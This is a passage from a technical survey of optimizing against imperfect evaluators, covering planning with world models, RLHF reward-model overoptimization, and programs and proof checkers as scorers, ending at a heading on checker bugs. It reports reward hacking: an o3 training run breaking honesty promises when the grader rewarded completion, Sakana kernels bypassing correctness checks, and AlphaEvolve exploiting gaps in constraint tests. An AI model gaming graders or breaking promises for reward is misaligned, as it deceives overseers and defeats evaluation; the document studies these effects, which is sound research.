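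Wang also found that more accurate models didn't necessarily lead to better planning. Planning worked about equally well with three single-network models, despite a twofold range in prediction error. An ensemble of three networks had the second-lowest error of the four models tested but the highest collision rate, 38 percent. With one design, increasing the training data from 25 to 400 episodes cut the error by a factor of 3.4 but left the average reward almost unchanged.

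### How far ahead to plan

*HaM-World* (2026) trains a model with a six-step horizon on simulated control tasks, then changes only the horizon to test its effect. The model's hidden state is organized partly like a physical system, with positions, momenta and an energy.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon | Return at best horizon | Return at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
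| Running (half-cheetah) | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

The best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, return was lower than with the original setting on three of the four tasks. The gains at 12 and 14 steps are probably somewhat overstated, since the researchers picked the best of several noisy results. Planning 20 steps ahead took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

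The researchers attribute the losses to compounding prediction errors. On the finger task, prediction error rose from 0.72 after three steps to 11.55 after 20. On the reaching task it rose even higher, to 14.05, yet return fell by only 16 percent, compared with 86 percent on the finger task. Errors on different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but the mismatch suggests that something else also contributed.

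One possible cause of the lower return at 20 steps is that the number of plans stayed fixed while each plan grew from six steps to 20. Suppose that half of all possible actions are acceptable at each step. A random six-step plan then has a 1 in 64 chance of being acceptable throughout, so 128 random plans contain two acceptable ones on average. For a 20-step plan, the chance is about one in a million. The cross-entropy method does better than random drawing because it refines its plans, but its search is still harder at 20 steps than at six. The lower return therefore doesn't show by itself that the model was at fault.

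### Changing only the objective

In two papers about a small environment called TwoRoom, an independent researcher found a case where a planner that failed to reach distant goals needed neither of the apparent fixes, a longer horizon or a better model. The agent is a point that moves between two rooms through a door. The model under test, LeWorldModel, turns each camera image into a list of 192 numbers.

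Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, first reproduced the model. The original developers' released model reached 84 percent of goals 25 frames ahead when the agent had 50 steps, but 14 percent of goals 100 frames ahead when it had 150 steps. The developers had published both protocols. Singh's own version predicted the next step much better, yet it reached only 26 percent of the distant goals, while an older version with a larger prediction error reached 80 percent.

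Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, then looked for the cause. The planner minimizes the squared distance between the list of numbers for an imagined final state and the list for the goal. The average distance between the lists was 15.9 for states up to 20 units apart in the rooms, 20.6 for states 80 to 100 units apart, and 19.9 for states 150 to 300 units apart. Moving further from an already distant goal could therefore improve a plan's score. In 26 of the 37 failures with distant goals, the agent finished further away than it had started.

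Singh replaced only the planner's objective, keeping its 300 plans, 30 rounds and five-step horizon. The new objective used a network trained on recorded frames to estimate how many steps apart two situations are. With this learned score, success on the distant goals rose from 26 to 98 percent. Success reached 88 percent with a simpler score, based on positions estimated from the 192 numbers by a linear formula. The simpler score measures distance more accurately but doesn't account for the wall, whereas the learned score is 24 percent higher for pairs of points on opposite sides of it.

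The order was reversed on the original developers' model, where the linear score raised success from 14 to 70 percent and the learned score raised it only to 34 percent. This model predicts less accurately, so its imagined states look less like the real ones the scoring network had learned from. The network's error was 74 percent larger on imagined states than on real ones. Training it on both kinds reduced the gap to 11 percent, but the 34 percent success rate was measured after that fix. Singh concludes that a learned score suits accurate models and that a simple one is safer otherwise. The evidence comes from one environment, with one training run per model and 50 episodes per test.

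### Telling planner failures from model failures

Replacing one part of the system with an exact version shows whether that part is causing the failures. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) did this on Push-T with a small model trained on 206 human demonstrations. The planner compares 256 plans of 12 steps, centred on what a learned policy would do. A simulator can replace the model when the policy proposes plans, when the planner scores them, or both. Over 15 training runs, exact scoring increased the share of the target that the block covered by 12.2 percentage points, while exact proposals alone brought no detectable gain. Even the best version of the learned model predicted an average of 10.9 pixels of progress for the plans it chose, but they achieved an average of 1.2.

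The training data mattered more than either replacement. Demonstrations show only what people chose to do, but a planner has to judge actions that people would not have chosen. A model trained only on demonstrations reached 43.8 percent coverage with planning, compared with 72.1 percent for its policy without planning. Adding simulated outcomes of randomly altered actions to the training data raised the planner's coverage to 78.4 percent. This was about the same as the 78.3 percent reached by plain imitation of the demonstrations, although the planner completed the task more often.

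Yin and colleagues instead kept the model and changed how the planner samples plans. They call a failure a *search error* if a different planner could have avoided it with the same model, objective and computing budget. The models they tested take actions in blocks of five, and in the training data the actions within a block are usually similar. The standard planner samples all five independently, so they largely cancel out and the planner rarely tries a sustained movement in one direction. If each action has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, about half the spread in the Push-T training data. Yin and colleagues' planner samples one action per block and repeats it five times.

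Changing the planner cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes across nine combinations of model and task. So at least 55 percent of the reported failures were search errors, with a lower confidence limit of 38 percent. On the Wall task, changing the planner removed 11 of one model's 13 failures, while switching to a newer model removed only two. The gain disappeared when the new planner started with a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 1.

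These search errors are not a sign that the planner should have considered more plans. Both planners used the same number, up to 9,000 per planning round. The definition also includes plans that the model overrates, if another planner would have avoided them. Yin and colleagues measured such cases with a planner that executes the single plan with the best score, whereas the cross-entropy method executes the average of its best plans. Both repeated each action five times, on the same 24 Push-T tasks:

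| Planner | Successes | Predicted distance from goal | Actual distance | Movements outside training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best plans | 21 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.7% |
| Single best plan | 6 | 0.132 | 0.535 | 35.4% |

The distances are medians in the model's own units. The two planners also adjust their searches differently, so averaging may not explain the whole gap. Still, an averaged plan is less likely to be an extreme one that scores well because of a single prediction error.

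### Planning close to an existing policy

A planner can also use an existing policy as its base distribution, much as MuZero uses its prior. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a planner to π0.5, a robot policy that follows written instructions. The policy acts alone until a learned value function indicates that progress has stopped. The planner then searches for a short correction and returns control to the policy.

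The planner starts from the policy's next actions and varies them only in ways that are common in recorded data. A ten-step plan for the arm contains 60 numbers, but the planner changes them in only 13 combinations. Over 3,000 trials on ten tasks, with starting positions altered to make the policy fail more often, the planner raised the success rate from 72.6 to 81.5 percent. It succeeded in 369 trials that the policy alone would have failed, and failed in 102 that the policy alone would have completed.

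Two of the protections were tested separately on four of the tasks. Replacing the recorded combinations with smooth random variations lowered success from 80.9 to 76.2 percent. In a smaller test, using one value network instead of the average of five lowered success from 82.3 to 74.0 percent. Neither change required considering fewer plans. The protections were still incomplete. In a task with a thin wine bottle, the model predicted successful grasps that didn't happen, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over.

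### Tuning horizon, plans and penalty

A designer should check the objective before adjusting any of these settings. Singh did this by comparing scores with true distances, which required only recorded positions and no planning, and found a fault that more search could not have fixed. If a simulator is available, the designer can also score the same plans exactly, as Pandya did, to measure the possible gain from better scores.

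Designers need to test the horizon and the number of plans together. Wang tried horizons of 5, 10 and 20 steps with 20 to 200 plans, and every model did badly with 20 plans of 20 steps. At each horizon, the designer can increase the number of plans until return stops improving. If longer horizons still give lower returns, prediction errors are the more likely cause, and the remedy is a shorter horizon or a better model. If adding plans at a fixed horizon lowers return, the planner is probably exploiting the model, and the designer should try a penalty or keep plans closer to familiar behaviour.

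A penalty's usefulness depends on how well its warning signal predicts the outcome the penalty is meant to prevent. Wang recommends first checking the signal against recorded outcomes, rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3, and then using the smallest λ that meets the safety target. The signal for a collision penalty should be checked against collisions, and the signal for an exploitation penalty against how far a plan's real return falls short of its imagined return. The test should include plans that the planner would choose, because Pandya's model looked accurate on recorded actions but failed on others.

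The best λ also depends on the horizon, even though the program stores them as separate numbers. Suppose each imagined step earns a reward of 1, and uncertainty starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.1 per step. Over six steps, the total reward is 6 and the total uncertainty is 2.1. Over 20 steps, the totals are 20 and 21. At λ = 1, the six-step plan scores 3.9 and the 20-step plan scores −1, so the planner would choose standing still over the longer plan if standing still earned nothing and carried no uncertainty. A designer who lengthens the horizon therefore has to tune λ again.

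## Optimizing against reward models, 2022 to 2026

The two settings can depend on each other even more closely in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a language model on people's preferences. In the best-known experiments on this method, the usual trust setting had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early.

### From comparisons to scores

The developer first collects comparisons. The generator writes two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. A reward model then learns to give each response a score r that accounts for these choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

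probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that chance to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the choices people made. The comparisons cover responses that the generator normally writes, so scores for very different responses are largely guesswork.

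Best-of-N uses the finished reward model only to pick among responses, whereas reinforcement learning uses it to change the generator. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, so the number of training steps sets the search effort. Developers usually subtract a *KL penalty* from the score. The penalty is the KL divergence from the base distribution multiplied by a weight, which is the trust setting.

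### A reward model in place of people

Finding the point where optimization starts to do harm requires measuring true quality at every stage, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores, the *gold* scores, as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized a generator against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

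In this design, the response with the higher gold score won every comparison, whereas human raters are inconsistent. The design also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they want. Such a gap appeared when a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

With both methods the gold score rose and later fell. Gao and colleagues described it with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence:

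- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The researchers used the square root of KL divergence because KL divergence grows with the square of distance. Shifting a normal distribution by x standard deviations gives a KL divergence of x²/2 nats. The constants α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods, and this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how much true quality the search gains at first, and β describes how fast the evaluator's errors reduce that gain. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, where the formula still held. The formula therefore predicted the later results, although the range they added, from 6 to 10 nats, is not very wide.

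### Where best-of-N peaks

The best-of-N formula equals αd − βd², and its slope is α − 2βd. The slope reaches zero at

d = α / 2β

The KL divergence at the peak is therefore α²/4β², and the gain in gold score is α²/4β. For large N the divergence is close to log N − 1, so the best N is about exp(1 + α²/4β²). The table uses invented constants, with α = 1 throughout:

| N | KL divergence | Gain with β = 0.25 | Gain with β = 0.20 |
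|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | **1.00** | 1.20 |
| 1,408 | 6.3 | 0.94 | **1.25** |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

A better evaluator, with β lower by a fifth, makes the best N nearly ten times larger but raises the peak by only a quarter. The decline after the peak is gradual because KL divergence grows slowly with N. The gain disappears only at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. With β = 0.25, reaching that point would take about 24 million candidates.

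By the same calculation, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Larger proxies had a smaller β with both methods. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on proxy size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came from a slower decline. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times made no difference.

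Gao and colleagues compared generators of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the proxy overestimated them by almost the same amount. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger generator to exploit the proxy sooner. The larger generator gained less from optimization because it started from a higher level.

### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

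Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, as it should have if it kept the generator away from the proxy's errors. Runs with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. A heavier penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve, where the researchers could also have stopped an unpenalized run.

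The weight of the penalty looked like a setting for trust in the reward model, and it was separate in the code from the number of training steps, but increasing it had the same effect as training for fewer steps. At equal KL divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalized runs but no higher gold scores, so the proxy overrated them more.

A likely reason is that a KL penalty mostly limits distance from the base distribution, penalizing every departure alike whether or not the evaluator is reliable there. The penalty that Yu and colleagues added to best-of-N depends on how unfamiliar each response is to the reward model, so it can reorder the candidates.

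Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on details of their training setup. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, restrains how far each step moves the generator from a recent version of itself. This built-in restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

Their formula suggests another remedy, which is to replace the evaluator along the way. Suppose the developer collects new comparisons and trains a new reward model k times, and the generator covers a distance of d/k with each one. Every stage then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k stages add up to

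d(α − β log d + β log k)

The refreshed evaluators thus add βd log k. With β = 0.2, d = 5 and four reward models (k = 4), this is 1.39. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances are additive. The researchers tested neither assumption.

### Equal KL, unequal optimization

Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-N partly because each training step starts where the previous one ended. If the steps keep going in the same direction, the policy's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps, and KL divergence grows with the square of that number, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues observed.

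Drift unrelated to the score can add as much KL divergence as real selection. Suppose one response in 20 opens with "Certainly", and training happens to make every response do so. This change alone adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, about as much as best-of-54 sampling, although the responses are no better and may score no higher. A cap of 3 nats that allows real selection in one system may therefore allow almost none in another.

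Reinforcement learning and best-of-N looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score than against KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score for the same gain in the gold score, but it then peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-N. A developer comparing the methods is probably better off using the proxy score than KL divergence, though neither gives an exact match.

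### Training without a separate reward model

Since 2023 many developers have skipped the reward model. They start from the earlier formula for the best response probabilities under a KL penalty, in which β is the penalty weight and not the fitted constant. Solving it for the score gives

score = β × log(probability / base probability) + constant

The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison between two of them. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the generator directly on the comparisons. The generator's own probabilities replace the evaluator's scores, and training never samples new responses to score.

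Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimization in DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. They trained generators with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones written by people. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with a loose KL limit (low β) were often at their best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the training data, then got worse.

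Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the data do not specifically support the formula's logarithmic term. The smallest generator moved furthest from its starting point at a given β and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Correcting for the tendency to write longer summaries did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

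The training objective helps explain the decline, because it depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses in each pair change relative to each other. If the preferred response becomes half as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the objective improves, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues found that the preferred responses became less probable as training went on. Summaries improved during the first part of this fall and got worse later. Within each model size, how accurately the trained generator ranked pairs of responses did not indicate how good its summaries were, so the developer could not have used that accuracy to tell when the summaries were best.

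### Ensembles and the errors they share

A developer who keeps the reward model can train several and treat disagreement among them as a warning, as MOReL does with world models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design but replaced the single proxy reward model with an ensemble of five. They scored each response by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N, even with a quarter of the training labels wrong. In reinforcement learning it reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering quality. A KL penalty may therefore help more when combined with another protection than it did alone.

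Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary responses gave very different scores to responses from a generator optimized against one of them. Ensembles of reward models helped most when their members were pretrained separately. Members that differed only in the final fine-tuning on preferences shared more errors. No ensemble eliminated the exploitation of reward model errors. For instance, when every member overrated answers written as lists, the generator wrote more lists.

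Averaging reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are independent, the average of five models has an error of 0.45. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, that figure is 0.77, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.71. Disagreement between models also reveals only the errors they don't share. If all five give an answer an undeserved extra point because it contains a list, that error creates no disagreement, and using the lowest of the five scores does not remove it. Translation metrics trained on similar data had the same weakness.

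### Why rare, huge errors defeat a KL limit

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses another weakness of limiting KL divergence, which depends on how common very large errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution.

For example, let the score be true quality plus an independent error, and let the chance that the error exceeds M be 1/M². Training then moves a small share of the outputs to responses with errors above M and leaves the others alone:

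| Share of outputs moved | Their error is above | Gain in average score, at least | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

The average score grows without limit while the KL divergence from the base distribution shrinks towards zero. True quality stays at the base distribution's level because the outputs were chosen only for errors in their scores. No KL penalty, however large, removes the incentive to choose outputs this way.

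When errors are normally distributed, a policy can't raise its average score much by giving a few outputs extreme errors. An error above 10 standard deviations has a probability of about 10⁻²³, so giving 1 percent of outputs such an error uses 0.48 nats of KL divergence and adds only 0.1 to the average score. Using the same 0.48 nats to shift the whole distribution of scores upwards adds nearly one standard deviation, part of which is real quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, true quality can rise without limit as the KL penalty is loosened. They also measured the tails of existing reward models, which appeared to be light. This suggests that catastrophic failure is less likely, but it doesn't rule out ordinary overoptimization, because the declines that Gao and colleagues measured suggest that the errors of real reward models are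 not independent of quality, as the proof requires.

### What training changes and selection does not

Reinforcement learning differs from best-of-N in kind, as well as in strength and efficiency, because it changes the generator's parameters. The generator uses these parameters for every prompt, so whatever tended to accompany high scores in training becomes more common elsewhere too, including habits that the evaluator never rewarded as such. Best-of-N leaves the parameters unchanged, so candidates for the next prompt come from the same distribution as before, and a designer can restore the original system by setting N back to 1.

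Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology describes this. Let s be the amount of some trait in a response, and let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that one can read off the response itself,

change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

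Suppose 10 percent of responses have a certain trait, and 70 percent of these are correct, compared with 50 percent of the others. The reward depends only on correctness. If a training step makes each correct response 10 percent more probable and lowers the probability of incorrect ones to compensate, the trait's share rises from 10 to 10.4 percent. If the trait kept the same relative advantage at every step, its share would reach 87 percent after 100 steps.

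Soubki and colleagues tried this on a language model with half a billion parameters that learned to answer arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from the user, which was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time depending on the run, and only correct answers earned a reward. The trait was a tendency to follow wrong hints. Their covariance estimates closely matched the measured change in this tendency over 100 training steps. The match partly follows from algebra, since the equation is exact, but the experiment also showed that a few samples per question are enough to estimate the covariance during training.

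The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two quantities to predict, before training starts, how a behaviour will spread: the share of responses that already show it, and how much more reward those responses earn than average. Each batch reinforces the behaviour in proportion to the product of the two, so a behaviour in 1 percent of responses gets a tenth of the reinforcement of one in 10 percent that earns the same extra reward. Beam's developers found that this forecast was more accurate than one based only on how common a behaviour was beforehand. With it, they can adjust the evaluator early by changing the reward for a behaviour while it is still rare.

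### Siding with the grader

A generator may learn to do what the grader rewards rather than what its users or developers want, and this trait could spread in the same way. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a generator with this trait looks identical to one without it, so scores and ordinary tests don't distinguish them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model follows its grader's wishes or those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what it believes each prefers. The researchers trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents implied that the grader prefers one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so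 the copies could not simply imitate them. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows whose wishes the model follows. As a check, the researchers applied the method to models they had trained to please a known party, and in short programming tasks it identified the correct party each time.

They then applied it to successive stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

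| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader was said to reward completion | Promise broken when it was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the fall to 9 percent is the notable change. Its honesty depended on whether honesty appeared advantageous. Each rate comes from about 300 samples.

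Højmark and colleagues used 14 programming tests to study harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training progressed, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the explanation that models late in training are simply more suggestible. The shift toward the grader's preferences was stronger in some tests than in others.

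This does not happen to every model. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, so it is weak evidence of how common the effect is, but it suggests that reinforcement learning alone is not enough to produce it.

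Where the effect does occur, it undermines both settings. In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 exploited a flaw in the evaluator, and a best-of-10 sample included such a candidate about 1 percent of the time. If training raises that share to one in ten, the figure for best-of-10 rises to 65 percent. Reducing N no longer restores safe behaviour, because even a single draw exploits the flaw one time in ten. A KL limit would not necessarily have prevented the change either, since it requires only 0.37 nats of divergence. A quantilizer that uses the trained generator as its base distribution starts from behaviour already optimized against the evaluator.

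*Physics of RL*, a post with a deliberately simple mathematical model, proposes that the variety of training tasks helps explain why training would favour such a general trait over task-specific skills. A trick for one kind of task earns reward only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn it on every kind, so each additional kind of task may reinforce it. In this model, even a generator that very rarely reasons about its grader at first comes to do so habitually if the tasks are varied enough.

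In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* turned such arguments into measurable quantities. Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research split the change in a trait's frequency into the training pressures that cause it, and checked this breakdown on several training setups. Their framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, including seeking reward. This is awkward for developers, because adding varied tasks is the standard way to correct a generator that has learned a narrow shortcut.

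## Programs and proof checkers as evaluators, 2023 to 2026

A reward model learns what to score highly from examples, so nobody knows in advance where it is wrong. If the evaluator is an ordinary program, its designer can read exactly what it measures. But the code may contain a bug, or measure something slightly different from what the designer wanted, and a long enough search may find outputs that score well because of that flaw.

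### Evolving programs against a score

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a scoring program. One of its tasks was the cap set problem. The grid has three positions in each dimension, and the aim is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. FunSearch repeats four steps:

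1. The language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes variations on them.
2. The system runs each new program, which builds a set of points.
3. The scoring code rejects the set if three points lie on a line, and otherwise counts the points.
4. The best programs go into the collection that supplies the next prompts.

Any two points in this grid determine the third point on their line. FunSearch's record set in eight dimensions has 512 points, so the code can check it by looking up the third point for each of 130,816 pairs. The check is quick and exact, so extra search can't do any harm.

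AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines rather than a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needs thousands of model samples instead of millions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most and improved several. In their usual setup, each evolved program is itself a search method that has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. A single call to the language model can then set off millions of trials that each take little compute.

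This loop returns whatever scored highest, so it has no trust setting for its final answer. It does limit how much the score influences what it tries next. Island models evolve separate populations side by side, and MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each type, for example the best of each length. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), these techniques balance diversity against performance.

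### Exploited scoring programs

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Each kernel's score was its speed-up over PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and counted only if the kernel's output was correct. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. One user measured a threefold slowdown instead, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company admitted its system had sometimes bypassed the correctness check through a memory flaw in the evaluation code. Import AI (2025) credits an outside user with spotting the flaw.

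A memory exploit of this kind can be as simple as a kernel that does nothing. If the evaluation code runs the PyTorch version first and then gives the kernel the same memory for its output, the correct answer is already there. No kernel that computes the answer can be faster than one that does nothing. Sakana strengthened its evaluation code and revised its claims, as All Global News' *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back* reports.

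Georgiev and colleagues saw what they called a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. They scored mathematical objects that had to satisfy constraints, such as a function being positive everywhere. A program can test such a constraint at only finitely many points, and AlphaEvolve exploited the gaps between them. It also exploited unreliable answers in setups that queried cheap language models.

For example, suppose the code checks whether a function is negative anywhere between 0 and 1 by testing it at intervals of 0.01. The function −sin²(100πx) is zero at all 101 test points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. Doubling the number of points catches this function but not one that oscillates twice as fast. A sound test needs a margin. If the slope never exceeds 10 in magnitude and the value at every test point is at least 0.05, the function can't fall below zero, because no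 point is more than 0.005 from a test point. This test is pessimistic, since it rejects some valid functions in order to avoid accepting any invalid ones.

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the choice of scoring program is critical, and that evaluation needs careful design to resist exploits. Setting up a problem usually took them a few hours at most. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), another study of AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

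An exploit does more damage in an evolutionary loop than in best-of-N, because the exploiting program goes into later prompts and the model writes variations on it. If one new program in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator, there is about a 5 percent chance that 5,000 samples will include such a program, and a million samples almost certainly will. A stronger model that needs fewer samples isn't necessarily safer, since it may also be better at finding flaws.

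Such flaws are common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents that work in a computer terminal. Leading models, given only the task description, could cheat the scoring program on 323 of them (16 percent). To fix this, the researchers had one model look for exploits while another repaired the scoring program. The repeated attack and defence with KataGo was similar, and new attacks kept succeeding in that case. But a scoring program is easier to repair than a neural network, because a programmer can see the faulty line.

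### What a proof checker verifies

Some of AlphaEvolve's problems showed the limits of testing. A *Kakeya set* contains a line in every direction, and Georgiev and colleagues wanted small ones in grids whose side length is prime. The score was the average size over many large primes, so a construction that failed for an untested prime could still score well. To rule this out, they asked another AI system, Deep Think, for a general proof. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the three-dimensional proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and the researchers checked it by hand.

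Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The *kernel* is the part of the software that confirms that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results, regardless of who wrote the proof or how persuasive it looks. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of something that doesn't follow.

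Suppose that a share p of the generator's candidate proofs are correct and that the checker wrongly accepts a share f of the others. If the system searches until the checker accepts a proof, the chance that this proof is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Share of correct candidates | f = 1 in 1,000 | f = 1 in a million | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 50% | 100% |

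An evaluator that seems accurate is therefore nearly useless for a hard enough problem. With a sound checker, f is zero and every accepted proof is correct, however many candidates the system tries. More search then raises the chance of finding a correct proof. If one candidate in a million is correct, that chance is 63 percent after a million candidates and 99 percent after five million.

Limiting trust in a sound checker would only do harm. A quantilizer, for example, would limit the chance of choosing a rare correct proof, as it does for a rare brilliant plan.

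### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published AI-written refutations of a hypothesis that had stood since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a less important factor, it is 2 to the power of a constant times

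n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so no fixed c works. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

A scoring program like FunSearch's could not have identified this algorithm as an advance. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. It would therefore have looked like brute force in any timing test, and only a proof could show that it was better.

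The proof did not have to be readable to pass the checker. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis, called the first version OpenAI sent completely unreadable, according to a Chinese news report (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*). Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, noted another a month later.

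OpenAI's Lean proof proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper does. Szeider read the formal statement and confirmed that it expresses the intended result and that the weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis. Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended result, because it has no access to what was intended.

### Bugs in the checker

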